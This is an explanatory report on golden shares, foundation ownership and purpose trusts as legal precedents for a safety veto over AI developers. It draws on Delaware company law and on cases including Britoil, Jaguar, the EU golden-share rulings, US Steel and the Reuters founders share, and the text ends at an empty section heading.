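# Golden shares, foundation ownership and purpose trusts as precedents for a safety veto over AI development

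## How special shares, foundations and trusts control a company

A safety veto is a power to stop or delay an AI developer's training, internal use or release of a model on safety grounds. Its holder is a guardian body, meaning a trust, foundation, committee or government office that has a special power over a company in order to protect a purpose. Such vetoes are new in AI, but similar powers have long existed in other industries. Governments kept special shares in telephone and electricity companies that they privatised, foundations control the Danish companies Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, and a trust owns the Guardian newspaper. Two leading AI developers have adopted similar arrangements. A trust elects directors at Anthropic, and a nonprofit foundation has powers over OpenAI. How much a guardian body could do to stop a model depends on company law.

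### Shareholders, directors and managers

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who invest in it. They receive shares in return for their money, and an ordinary share carries a claim on the profits and a vote. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and other officers to run the daily business. A founding document, the charter, sets the rights of the shares and the powers of the board, while bylaws cover procedure. Details vary by country. Delaware's rules matter most here because many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in that state.

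Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board manages the company's business or directs those who manage it, unless the charter gives that power to someone else. A shareholder with 90 percent of the votes therefore cannot order an engineer to shut down a computer. She can replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive, who can give the order. Under the business judgment rule, described in the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, judges mostly defer to directors who act loyally and carefully. The rule should protect a board's decision to halt a product about as well as a decision to sell it.

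Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* provisions, each share has one vote, shareholders elect directors every year, and the candidates with the most votes win. Board decisions need a majority of the directors present. Most of what distinguishes guardian bodies comes from changing these defaults in the charter.

The most important change separates votes from profits. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* provisions, a company may issue several classes of share, with full, limited or no votes, and with special rights attached. If a founder keeps 100 shares with ten votes each and investors buy 900 shares with one vote each, the founder has a tenth of the profits and about 53 percent of the votes. A charter can also let one class elect its own directors, and can make a share's voting power depend on an outside event, including a finding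 by another body. For example, a guardian's share might carry no votes until a named testing institute concluded that a model was dangerous.

A power is worth little if other shareholders can later vote it away. Lawyers use the word "entrenchment" for rules that make a power hard to amend or abolish. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* provisions contain two useful ones. If a charter amendment would harm the special rights of one class of shares, that class gets a separate vote on it, so the holder of a one-share class can block the abolition of its own right. Also, if a charter requires an unusually large majority for some decision, repealing that requirement takes the same majority.

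Many mission-minded companies, Anthropic among them, are also public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. The form allows directors to put the public benefit ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, an informed and disinterested decision satisfies the balancing duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it, so a board has legal cover whether it pauses a model for safety or carries on. Directors owe no duty to the public the company is meant to benefit. Only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the shares, or in a listed company $2 million worth if that is less, may sue over the balance. *Golden Shares and Social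 Enterprise* (Thomas, 2022) cites a finding that only 8 percent of benefit corporations had produced the legally required report on their public benefit. In 2020, Delaware also dropped its rule that holders of two-thirds of the votes must approve a change back to an ordinary company.

### Golden shares, foundations, trusts and stewards

A golden share is a share with little or no economic value whose holder must consent to certain listed decisions, called reserved matters. A hypothetical company, Skerry Ferries, serves six islands. Investors own all the ordinary shares, and the islands' council owns one special share that pays no dividend. Under its charter, the company needs the council's consent to close a route or sell the fleet. The council has no say over fares, wages or the choice of chief executive, and it has a role only when someone proposes a reserved matter.

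Thomas found two American companies, the clothing maker Ziel and the art seller Creative Action Network, in which managers hold the votes and investors hold the rights to profit. An independent foundation can veto a sale or liquidation of the company, a change to its stated public benefit, and certain changes to the share structure. The people who make the foundation's decisions are not allowed to gain from them. The design draws on the experience of Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods. After Etsy went public in 2015, investors complained of poor sales growth, and in 2017 the board fired the chief executive. The company then disbanded the team in charge of its social mission. Purpose Economy, a group that promotes these structures, describes a version in which an independent nonprofit holds 1 percent of the votes and a veto. Governments can ask for more than a veto. According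 to Mallesons' *Back to the future*, the single "sovereign share" that Australia arranged to take in Austal's defence shipbuilding company also comes with rights to information and, in limited circumstances, a power to give directions.

Foundation ownership is control of a business by a foundation that has no owners of its own and must follow its charter. For example, the founder of Lind Hearing, an imaginary maker of hearing aids, might give a foundation shares with 60 percent of the votes, while outside investors own the rest. The foundation's charter requires it to keep the company independent and to pay for schools for deaf children. No heir inherits the foundation's shares, and its board members could not keep the money if the shares were sold. The model is well established in northern Europe. In the United States, tax law creates major obstacles to it (Sanders and Neitzel, 2025, *Steward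 Ownership*).

American founders have tended to use trusts instead. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of particular people. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead. Common law traditionally refused to recognise noncharitable purpose trusts because they had no identifiable beneficiary. Delaware allows them by statute, and Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) reports that people use them to look after car collections and cryogenically preserved bodies as well as businesses. Oregon went further in 2019 by creating a "stewardship trust" specifically to hold a business (Oregon State Bar, 2025). For example, the founder of an invented company, Marl Seeds, might put all its voting shares into a trust "to keep rare vegetable varieties on sale". Three trustees would elect the directors and could replace them if they dropped the rare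 varieties for more profitable ones. Anthropic has a trust of this kind. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by its lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes a special class of shares through which the trustees elect directors.

Steward-ownership is a broader idea, often put into practice through the other devices. It keeps voting control with people tied to the company's mission and separates that control from the right to profits. At Pell Software, another invented example, twelve employees hold all the votes and draw normal salaries but no dividends. An outside investor receives dividends but has no vote, and employees give up their votes when they leave. Sanders and Neitzel call the bar on paying profits to the people in control an "asset lock", but admit that the term is misleading because the company can trade its assets freely. Triodos' *Characteristics of steward-ownership*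 notes that EU countries have no dedicated legal form for such companies, so founders adapt foundations and golden shares. Working groups in Germany and the Netherlands have proposed one.

Most of these designs protect managers from investors, but a safety veto over an AI developer has to bind the managers. Thomas argues that in the two golden share companies, the foundation can stop a sale, but the structure does not oblige managers to put the mission first, and nobody outside can easily remove them. Stewards with no claim on profits might still badly want to finish a model, out of ambition or a belief that a rival would be more careless with it.

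### Blocking, appointing and owning

A guardian body can have the right to block specified decisions, the right to choose the directors, or outright ownership of the company. These powers work at quite different speeds. Suppose an AI developer called Tarn is forty days into a ninety-day training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. On Monday, its guardian body sees alarming test results.

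In theory, a right to block works fastest. If the charter lists the start of any large training run as a reserved matter, the guardian need only withhold its consent. The directors and officers then have no authority to begin, and a court can hold them to that. But Tarn's run started forty days ago, with consent. A veto over new decisions can't stop an activity already under way unless the charter also makes continuing it a reserved matter, say by requiring fresh consent every thirty days or after each round of tests. The guardian must also know what is happening inside the company, and it could miss a bad test result much more easily than the foundation with a golden share in Ziel could miss a sale of that company.

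Until recently, it was unclear whether Delaware would uphold a long list of vetoes over ordinary business. The founder of Moelis, an investment bank, had a contract that gave him consent rights over 18 kinds of company action, including borrowing more than $20 million. A Delaware trial court struck down most of the contested terms because they intruded on the board's authority. The state's Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the challenger had sued too late (Davis, Duffy and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*). It did not decide whether the terms were valid as a contract, but reasoned that the company could have adopted them through its charter. The legislature had meanwhile amended the law, effective August 2024, to permit such contracts with current or prospective shareholders. For a safety veto, the charter looks safer than a contract, and the guardian should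 own at least one share.

An appointment power, the right to elect and remove directors, gives its holder indirect control over a company's decisions. If Tarn's guardian owns all of a share class that elects three of the five directors, the Delaware Code normally lets it remove those three without giving a reason, although it may need cause if the board has staggered terms. Unless the charter forbids it, the guardian can act by signed consent, with no meeting or prior notice, so three new directors could be in place by Monday evening. If the charter forbids it, the guardian needs a shareholder meeting on at least ten days' notice, and it may have no right to call one. If the meeting were called on sixty days' notice, the maximum the Delaware Code allows, Tarn's run would end before the meeting took place.

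The new directors must then vote to stop the run. They can meet by telephone and outvote the other two, but a written decision without a meeting would need all five signatures. They then instruct the chief executive, and replace him if he refuses. If the ousted directors dispute their removal, a court decides who holds office. The weak point is that the veto depends on the new directors' own judgment. They owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and they may look at the same test results and let the run continue, in which case the guardian can only replace them again.

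Outright ownership is probably the strongest form of control over a period of years, but it doesn't make an urgent halt any faster. A foundation that owns every share in a company still has to work through the board, unless the charter gives it a direct power to order a halt, which Delaware law permits. Full ownership does mean that there are no other shareholders to outvote the foundation or sue. It also creates a conflict of interest that a golden share does not, because the foundation's income comes from the company and stopping a profitable model would cut the foundation's own budget.

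Some companies give certain directors a veto by requiring their affirmative vote for a decision to pass. Delaware law could weaken such a veto. A court may appoint a custodian if a divided board cannot reach the vote it needs, the shareholders cannot end the division, and the business faces irreparable injury. The custodian's normal task is to keep the business going. A company losing a great deal of money every week would have reason to ask a court to treat the deliberate use of a safety veto as this kind of deadlock, but it is unclear whether a judge would agree.

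### What a pause would demand

Traditional guardians mostly deal with rare and visible events, such as a takeover bid or a change to the charter. They often have weeks to think, and saying no leaves the company doing what it did before. Pausing AI development would instead require the guardian to halt a profitable activity, perhaps within days, on technical evidence that competent people interpret differently. The company's own staff would have produced much of that evidence. Rivals would carry on, so customers and researchers might leave, and the managers could argue, sometimes correctly, that the pause had merely handed the lead to a less careful company.

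No precedent matches all of these conditions. The older cases are still informative about how such powers behave under strain, provided one puts the same questions to each:

1. What exactly is the power? "Control" may mean a veto over five listed events or a right to elect two directors out of nine.
2. Who can remove it? The answer may be the guardian itself, a large majority of shareholders, a court or a government.
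3. Was it ever pressed? A power that has gone unused for so long that nobody knows whether its holder would use it, or whether anyone would obey, is a dormant right. A quiet record can mean that the threat worked or that nobody dared.
4. Did it hold? A guardian can win the vote and lose the argument a year later, when the company needs money.
5. What did using it cost, and who paid? Some of the bill can arrive before any veto. Ziel's founder said that many investors were reluctant to fund a company in which they had no votes.

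## Golden shares that let governments veto listed decisions

In the 1980s and 1990s British governments sold oil, telephone, electricity and defence companies to private investors, and often kept a golden share in them. According to Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament, they issued 51 golden shares and still held 20 in November 1998. Ministers intended some to keep companies in British hands permanently for defence or strategic reasons, and others to protect newly privatised companies from takeover bids for a few years. A government letter published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, apparently from late 1987, draws this distinction and puts Amersham, which made radioactive materials for medicine, in the temporary group.

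### Writing the share

The newest British golden share is also among the easiest to read. In December 2024 EP Group, a Czech company that was buying Royal Mail's parent, promised the government a special share in Royal Mail. EP Group's *Deed of Undertaking* (2024) contains the terms. The share has a face value of £1, with no vote and no dividend. Without its holder's written consent, Royal Mail cannot:

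- move its headquarters or centre of operations out of the United Kingdom
- restructure itself in order to move its tax residence abroad
- change the terms of the share.

The ban on changing the terms entrenches the veto. The government may give up the share at any time but may transfer it only to a successor authority, and Royal Mail's owners cannot use compulsory buyout rules to take it.

Some of the detailed terms of Royal Mail's golden share would be important in a safety veto. The consent requirement ends if the company's board decides, acting reasonably and on independent advice, that Britain has imposed unfair new taxes that hurt Royal Mail but not its competitors. The company can then buy back the share and cancel it. So the board that the veto restrains also decides whether the veto has ended. Under another clause, outsiders who deal with Royal Mail need not check whether it has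 obtained consent, so a contract that breached the veto might still stand. With a similar clause, an AI developer could sell access to a model before its guardian had agreed, and the customer might be entitled to keep that access.

The share gives the government no information beyond what any shareholder can demand. The government's wider rights come from the rest of the deed, which is a contract. For five years it can require an annual statement of compliance and have the owner pay for a monitor from a large accountancy firm. The promise not to take money out of Royal Mail unless its debts are under control and its service has improved also lasts five years. The share has no end date, and a minister has confirmed that it will survive a change of owner (Parallel Parliament, 2024). From about 2030, the government will probably have a veto without a monitor. That does little harm when the forbidden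 act is moving a headquarters, but an AI developer's guardian would need inspectors for as long as it had a veto.

Older British golden shares often stopped shareholders from removing an ownership cap in the company's articles of association, the British equivalent of a charter and bylaws. At the defence company BAE Systems, no foreign investor may control more than 15 percent of the votes, and the business secretary must consent to any change in that rule. The cap prevents a foreign takeover but does not limit total foreign ownership, which BAE Systems' *Individual foreign shareholding restrictions* puts at about 66 percent.

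Drafters also have to decide when the share ends. Most of the 20 that remained in 1998 had no time limit. The one in AEA Technology had a fixed end date in 1999, and those in the naval dockyards at Rosyth and Devonport would end when certain nuclear works were completed. A fixed date lets bidders wait for the share to expire. After the government redeemed its shares in the twelve regional electricity companies in the mid-1990s, buyers took over all but one within two years, according to the Financial Times' *Golden shares*. This suggests that the shares had deterred bidders. Tying the end to an event, as at the dockyards, seems a better model for a safety veto, because nobody can name the year in which powerful models will stop being dangerous.

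### Britoil and Jaguar

The golden share in Britoil, a North Sea oil producer, went beyond a right of consent. It gave the government voting control even if someone else owned most of the ordinary shares, according to NZPA-Reuter's *B.P. bid rejected*. In 1982 Nigel Lawson, then energy secretary, told Parliament that the share would be "the most formidable deterrent" to any buyer the government considered unacceptable. Another minister promised "effective safeguards for Britoil's independence".

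BP tested those promises in December 1987 with a £2.27 billion bid for Britoil. The Treasury replied that it would use its golden share to stop any bidder from gaining control of Britoil's board. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher repeated this intention in a letter in January 1988, but qualified it with "in present circumstances" (Thatcher, 1988). BP kept buying, and by late February it owned about 80 percent of the ordinary shares.

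Lawson, by now chancellor, then announced a deal with BP (Hansard, 1988). BP agreed to raise exploration spending in the North Sea from about £200 million a year for the two companies combined to between £300 million and £325 million a year by 1990. It would run its British, Norwegian and Irish oil exploration and production from Glasgow, avoid any fall in total staff numbers in Glasgow and Aberdeen, and agree the choice of Britoil's chairman with the government. In return, ministers would not use the golden share as long as BP kept its word. Lawson said that if BP broke it, the government could still remove Britoil's entire board.

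John Smith, for the Opposition, said BP had correctly judged that the government would not stand by its own assurances. Lawson answered that the share was meant to deter unacceptable buyers, and that BP was acceptable. Both men could cite ministers' statements from 1982, because ministers had never settled whether the share was meant to keep Britoil independent or only to block unacceptable buyers.

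The government gave up its golden share in Britoil in July 1990. In Hansard (1990), the energy minister, Peter Morrison, credits BP with a 24.5 percent increase in the reserves of Britoil's producing fields and about 500 extra jobs. According to Morrison's opponent Frank Dobson, Parliament's energy committee had not been convinced that BP had acted in the spirit of its promises on Scottish employment, and had wanted the government to keep the share for the time being. Some of the 87 wells that BP counted towards its drilling plans were on acreage it had since sold, although Morrison had been assured that the drilling would go ahead.

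The golden share did not keep Britoil independent, but it let the government win promises that BP would otherwise have had little reason to make. A guardian body with a safety veto would face a similar temptation to trade its veto for concessions. A developer that badly wanted to release a model might offer more money for safety research, more computing power for outside testers and a seat on a committee. These would all be worth having, but the model would still be released.

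Jaguar's golden share was narrower in scope. The carmaker's articles barred anyone from holding more than 15 percent of the company until 31 December 1990, and lifting the bar early required both the trade secretary's consent and a 75 percent vote of the shareholders. By October 1989 Ford and General Motors were both pursuing Jaguar. On 31 October the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, told Parliament that he would consent if the shareholders voted for the change. He explained that speculation about how he might use his powers was unsettling the company, and that the share had little more than a year to run (Hansard, 1989).

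Nobody had asked him to do it. Prokesch (1989), in *Britain Eases Curb On Jaguar*, reported that the decision surprised the company. A written answer in Hansard's *Jaguar plc* shows that Jaguar's chairman learned of it at 11.45 that morning, less than four hours before Parliament did. Ford soon agreed to pay $2.38 billion for Jaguar. General Motors declined to bid and said publicly Ford's price "could not be justified", according to Honest John's *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion* (1989).

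Opposition members asked why Ridley had not first bargained for assurances on jobs and research, as Lawson had done with BP. Ridley replied that the golden share had never covered the location of plants or research, and that it would soon expire, leaving him no power over a later bidder. Both points were fair, but they also show how quickly a guardian body can lose a veto that binds the company but lets the holder waive it.

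Most British golden shares have also ended, usually with less controversy. The Independent reported that the Treasury at one point had trouble recalling how many it still owned. In May 2003 the government still held golden shares in National Grid Transco, Scottish Power and Belfast's airport, according to Hansard (2003). The most prominent ones that remain today are in BAE Systems and the engine maker Rolls-Royce, and the National Audit Office's *List of Companies in Government by Department* (2015) includes both. The Royal Mail share has since been issued, according to Vox Markets' *Billionaire owner Kretinsky named chair of Royal Mail*.

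### The European Court's test

European law removed some of the other golden shares. The European Union's treaties protect the free movement of capital between member states, and a golden share can deter foreign investors even if its terms treat every nationality alike. In a series of cases beginning in 2002, the European Court of Justice allowed a government to keep such a power only if it served a serious public interest, such as secure energy supplies, and went no further than that purpose required. The power also had to be governed by objective criteria, so that investors could know in advance when the government might act, and investors had to be able to challenge its decisions in court.

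The court decided three of these cases on 4 June 2002. Portugal had limited foreign holdings in privatised companies and required ministerial approval for stakes above 10 percent. The court ruled against both measures, partly because Portugal's economic policy goals could not justify them. France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine required approval for any holding above a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company, and allowed the minister to oppose the transfer of certain subsidiaries. The court accepted that France could legitimately protect its petroleum supplies in a crisis. But the French decree gave no criterion for refusal beyond the national interest, so investors could not tell when the minister would refuse, and the court found this discretion too wide.

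Belgium won. It held golden shares in Distrigaz, a gas company, and in SNTC, which ran pipelines. They differed from the French share in several ways:

- **Scope.** The minister could intervene over strategic assets, such as the pipelines, and over particular management decisions about them. Who bought the company's shares was not his concern.
- **Timing.** The company did not need approval in advance. It gave notice of certain transactions, and the minister had to object within strict time limits.
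- **Criteria.** He could object only if a decision threatened the country's energy policy objectives.
- **Review.** He had to give formal reasons, and the company could challenge them in court.

The phrase "energy policy objectives" is imprecise, and on its own it might not have saved the scheme. It probably helped that the minister could apply it only to a short list of physical assets. The Belgian timing rule would need more thought in a safety veto. If the guardian has to object before a deadline, a guardian that is slow, short of staff or badly informed will let the model through. If the company has to wait for consent, the same guardian will hold up harmless work, and managers will press for the veto's removal. A drafter might use the Belgian rule for routine training and require explicit consent once a model has failed a dangerous-capability test.

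Britain lost its case in 2003 over the government's special share in the airport operator BAA, which protected a 15 percent cap on any one holder's votes and gave ministers a veto over the disposal of certain airports. Britain argued that these were ordinary terms of private company law, which any investor could accept or avoid. The court disagreed because the state had used its public powers to put them in place. Britain had offered no public-interest justification as an alternative defence.

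The Volkswagen case of 2007 concerned a German law of 1960 rather than a golden share in the strict sense. The law capped every shareholder's votes at 20 percent and required a majority of more than 80 percent for major decisions, instead of the 75 percent usual in German companies. The state of Lower Saxony could therefore block those decisions with about a fifth of the shares. The federal and state governments could also each appoint two members of the supervisory board. Germany said the law protected workers and small shareholders but could not show that protecting them required these powers. It repealed the cap and the appointment rights but kept the 80 percent rule, and in 2013 the court held that this complied with its 2007 judgment.

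These rulings restrict EU member states, so they probably would not apply to a private foundation that received a golden share by agreement with a company's founders, or to a British government share now that the country has left the EU. The Belgian terms are still worth copying because they let a company know which decisions the government can veto and how long it must wait for an answer. Knowing this would also reassure an AI developer's investors.

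### U.S. Steel and Granite City

Golden shares were rare in the United States when the Japanese company Nippon Steel offered nearly $15 billion for U.S. Steel, as Holland & Knight (2025) point out. President Biden blocked the takeover on his way out of office. President Trump at first promised to do the same, then allowed it in return for a national security agreement, effective 13 June 2025, and a single share of "Class G" preferred stock. The Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* lists the decisions that need consent:

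- reducing the investments that Nippon Steel had promised
- closing or idling U.S. Steel's plants
- moving production or jobs out of the United States
- changing the company's name or moving its headquarters
- buying competing American businesses
- certain decisions on trade, labour and foreign sourcing.

The government can also appoint one of the three independent directors. *Trump administration offers details of its 'golden share' in US Steel deal* (Boak and Levy, 2025) cites an anonymous source who said the president could veto the choice of the other two.

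This list covers much more of the company's daily business than Royal Mail's, and the choice of holder is even more unusual. While Trump is president, the charter requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". Under any other president, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House said that the share belonged to whoever was president, which contradicts the charter's wording. The companies had not published the full agreement when the takeover closed, so outsiders had to piece together its terms from securities filings and officials' statements.

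The first test of the golden share came within three months. In early September 2025 U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois from November. The plant had not made its own steel since the company idled its last blast furnace in 2023. The company said it would keep paying the roughly 800 workers, and it may have hoped that a plant with a full payroll would not count as closed or idle. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called this "nonsense". Paoli's *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Lutnick telephoned the chief executive, David Burritt, and told him Trump would use the golden share. On 19 September the company reversed its decision. Cowden's *USS to continue production at Granite City after 'golden share' pressure* quotes a spokesperson saying only that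 the company had "found a solution".

The White House said it had intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025), although several headlines called this a veto. U.S. Steel declined to discuss that account. Because the authority was reportedly threatened rather than invoked, no court has had to decide whether stopping production while paying the staff amounts to idling a plant. The timing leaves little doubt that the pressure worked, and it took about two weeks. But the administration also controlled steel tariffs, and few steelmakers would risk a dispute with it over one mill. A foundation putting similar pressure on an AI company would have only its legal rights to rely on.

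The reprieve may also be short, because the agreement's protections for Granite City expire in 2027, while those for the company's other plants run until 2035. In December 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would restart a blast furnace at Granite City, citing customer demand, which may do more for the plant's future than the golden share can.

The government organised its supervision only after the dispute. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (20 November 2025), Trump delegated his consent powers to William Kimmitt, the commerce under secretary for international trade, and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the same department, as the government's director. Both appointments last as long as the men remain government employees, unless Trump decides otherwise, so neither man is independent of the White House.

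By September 2026 the share was influencing talks between U.S. Steel and the United Steelworkers union. Labour experts told Bloomberg Law, in an article republished by Portside as *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026), that the union could start from job protections it would normally have to bargain for. They also thought that the need for federal review might make the company more cautious about wages, because it could no longer adjust its investments freely if the market turned. The list of decisions subject to veto does not cover moving work to non-union plants inside the United States, which was one of the union's main fears when it opposed the takeover. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, called the share "a wild card" in the hands of a president who was not a consistent supporter of unions.

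The administration has also taken stakes in other companies, but as ordinary shares rather than golden shares. Paoli notes that an $8.9 billion deal made the government the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, and that another deal made the Defense Department the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare earth miner. A government that held ordinary shares in an AI developer would have the same conflict of interest as a foundation that owned the developer.

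### What a closed list buys

A closed list has several advantages for a drafter. Investors can read it before investing and estimate what it might cost them. Managers know which decisions they must refer to the guardian. The guardian does not have to understand the whole business, and if the company ignores the guardian, a judge can compare what the company did with what the list forbids. Private golden shares work in the same way, as with the founders share that trustees have held in the news agency Reuters.

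Whoever writes the list has to foresee the harmful decision. Jaguar's share covered who could buy the company but not what it did with its factories. U.S. Steel's covers moving jobs to Mexico but not to a non-union mill in Arkansas. Suppose an AI developer's charter makes "public release of a new model" a reserved matter. That would not clearly cover using the model internally to write the company's software, offering a "preview" to two hundred corporate customers, or releasing an old model under the same name after so much extra training that it is effectively new, though any of these might be dangerous.

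A drafter could close the gaps by adding a catch-all, such as "any other decision that creates a serious risk to the public", but the list would lose much of the certainty that made it attractive. Managers and the guardian would argue about what the phrase meant when they had the least time. The Belgian approach of listing assets seems more promising. An AI developer's charter could list the trained model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the company's largest computing clusters, and require consent for any new use or transfer of them above a stated scale. The company would find it harder to avoid this requirement by relabelling a decision, although it could still train a dangerous model on rented computers unless the clause covered those too.

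A list of reserved matters cannot make the holder use its veto for the right reasons. Ministers let BP buy Britoil because they liked the buyer. Ridley preferred to let the market settle Jaguar's future. Lutnick used a national security agreement to keep a mill open in Illinois, which may have been good for the town but was only loosely connected with defence. Belgium's rules on reasons and court review would help against a guardian that vetoed too much, but much less against one that stayed silent, because a judge would have no written decision to examine. A charter could partly address this by requiring the guardian to publish a decision to approve or veto, with reasons, each time a reserved matter came before it.

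## The Reuters founders share and the Thomson takeover

The golden share in the news agency Reuters belongs to a company run by private trustees, whose only task is to protect a set of principles about news, whereas the golden shares in Britoil and U.S. Steel belonged to governments with many other aims. In 2007 the Reuters trustees had to decide whether to let one family take control of the agency, although their first principle barred any single interest from doing so.

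### A share that votes only in an emergency

The Trust Principles date from 1941, when British newspaper associations owned Reuters and feared wartime censorship and propaganda. In a pamphlet about its own history, the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2017) sums up the original principles as three rules. No single interest, group or faction should dominate Reuters. Nobody should interfere with its integrity, independence or freedom from bias. Reuters should also devote enough resources to keep its leading position in international news and information.

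In 1984 the owners, by then mainly newspaper publishers in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, decided to list Reuters on the stock market. Anyone with enough money could have bought control, so the owners set up the Reuters Founders Share Company to hold a single founders share. Its directors are the trustees. The share let them limit every other shareholder to 15 percent and veto certain changes to Reuters' constitution. A holding above the limit would have lost its votes until Reuters' board sold the excess.

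Rupert Murdoch, who had already accepted independent national directors as guardians at Times Newspapers, was apparently the first to test the cap. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, a former Danish foreign minister who chaired the trustees from 2013, told the story in *Principles and power*, an interview on The Baron, a website edited by a former Reuters correspondent. He had heard it from his predecessor, so the details may be embellished. Around the time of the flotation Murdoch, then a director of Reuters, built up a stake of more than 15 percent. The trustees said they would sell the excess if he did not, and suggested that he might get a better price by selling it himself, which he did. Such a threat would likely work because the trustees only had to compare Murdoch's stake with a number in the constitution, and enforcing the cap cost Reuters nothing.

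The trustees could also outvote all the other shareholders combined. Under the current rights, which the pamphlet describes as broadly matching the old ones, the founders share gains votes when an investor whom the trustees have not approved reaches 15 percent, or when someone acquires or tries to acquire control with 30 percent or more. If a bidder bought 400 of a company's 1,000 ordinary votes, the founders share would carry more than 1,000 votes. The trustees could then defeat any resolution the bidder proposed, or pass one of their own, even if every other shareholder sided with the bidder.

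The articles of association for the British half of the merged group, included in Reuters' *Form 6-K* (2008), also protected the founders share itself. The share had a face value of £1, and its holder could defeat any resolution to change or abolish its rights. The company also needed the holder's consent to issue any shares that differed from the ordinary ones, so it could not bypass the trustees by creating a new class of share. However, the company's own directors decided, by resolution, whether someone had crossed the threshold. That helps against a bidder who would dispute this in court, but less when the directors welcome the bidder. In an AI developer's charter, an outside tester should probably decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because the board will often want to release it.

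### Why the trustees said yes to Thomson

In early 2007 Thomson, a Canadian information company, proposed to take over Reuters in a deal worth £8.7 billion. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, would own about 53 percent of the merged business. The deal needed the backing of the 15 trustees, as Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007) pointed out, and they gave it, although they could have used the founders share to stop the takeover.

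Unions on both sides of the Atlantic were furious. Barry Fitzpatrick of Britain's National Union of Journalists called the safeguards "worthless" and accused the trustees of riding "a coach and horses" through the Principles. Reuters had 17,000 staff, and the companies had promised shareholders more than $500 million a year in savings within three years. The unions expected much of the savings to come from job cuts and feared that the quality of the journalism would suffer.

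The trustees argued that the takeover would secure Reuters' finances, and that Thomson and Woodbridge had given convincing assurances backed by legal protections. Ellemann-Jensen, who had been a trustee since 2001, told The Baron that French Impressionist paintings hung on the board's floor in Fleet Street at his first meeting. The paintings were gone by the second meeting, and Reuters had sold the building by the third. He concluded that Reuters could no longer meet its obligation to devote enough resources to its leading position, and said it would have continued "down the drain" if the trustees had refused the takeover.

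In a letter quoted in The Baron's *Trust Principles chief* (2013), David Ure, a former Reuters executive director, accepted that the sale might have been the right decision but denied that it was a fire-sale. If he was right, the trustees had more room to refuse the sale, or to hold out for better terms, than Ellemann-Jensen's account suggests.

They did get terms. Woodbridge agreed to:

- apply the Principles to the whole merged group, including Thomson's old businesses
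- use its votes to support the Principles
- obtain the trustees' consent before passing its majority to anyone who had not agreed to support them
- let the founders share's old rights revive if its own stake fell to 35 percent or less.

It would be hard to call this a simple waiver.

Thomson needed the trustees not to use their veto, and they got binding promises in return, so the deal was more a trade than a waiver. But the trustees gave up a limit that anyone could check against the share register, and most of what they got depends on their own vigilance. Woodbridge said that the Principles matched the way it already did business, so promising to support them probably required little change. It conceded more by accepting a limit on whom it could sell to.

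The trustees also gave Woodbridge an approval that they cannot withdraw while the Thomson family controls it, although they can enforce their contract with the company. By contrast, when Nigel Lawson let BP buy Britoil, he kept the power to remove Britoil's board if BP broke its promises. A guardian body that consents to the release of an AI model should keep the power to withdraw its consent, because evidence of danger may appear after the release.

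The Principles made the decision easier to defend because one rule barred control by a single interest, another required Reuters to stay among the leaders, and nothing established which took priority. An AI developer's charter could easily contain the same conflict. If the guardian must prevent dangerous releases and also keep the company at the frontier, on the theory that a careful company ought to lead, managers can defend almost any release as serving the second aim. The drafter should state which aim prevails.

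### The sale of the financial data business

In 2013 The Baron asked Ellemann-Jensen what the trustees would do if the owners tried to sell the news business. He guessed that they would use the founders share to prevent it, and said he would recommend this to his board. When asked whether the Thomson bid had shown that the trustees could not block a deal that both buyer and seller wanted, he paused for a long time and said, "You've got a point there, of course," but maintained that the trustees could have refused. Ure thought such powers were like nuclear weapons and best left unused, and that a growing business protected the Principles better.

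In January 2018 Thomson Reuters agreed to sell 55 percent of its financial and risk division, a financial data business that included the old Reuters terminals, to a group led by the private equity firm Blackstone. Norton Rose Fulbright (2018), the law firm that advised the trustees separately from the company, put the proceeds at about $17 billion. Thomson Reuters kept all of Reuters News, which received a 30-year contract to supply the division with news.

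The Baron's editorial *Safeguarding Reuters* observed that the Principles evidently stood in the way of the sale. The trustees agreed to change them. The Baron's *Trust Principles* (2018) reported two planned changes, and two of the five current principles do differ from the 2017 wording. The first used to say that "Thomson Reuters" should never pass into the hands of any one interest, but now protects only "Reuters". The third, on supplying unbiased and reliable news, has changed in the same way. The ban on control by one interest therefore no longer covers the group's legal, tax and data businesses.

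The trustees seem to have gained something too. When the sale closed, the company amended its articles and its agreements with the trustees and Woodbridge, and added a "Reuters Support Agreement" (Thomson Reuters, 2018). Under Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles*, the company must now seek the trustees' prior consent to any sale of Reuters News or other material transaction involving it. The 2017 pamphlet does not list this right, so the trustees may well have obtained it in the 2018 negotiations. If so, they exchanged a broad principle for a narrower but much clearer veto, and no longer have to guess whether the founders share would let them stop a sale of the newsroom.

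### The trustees' powers today

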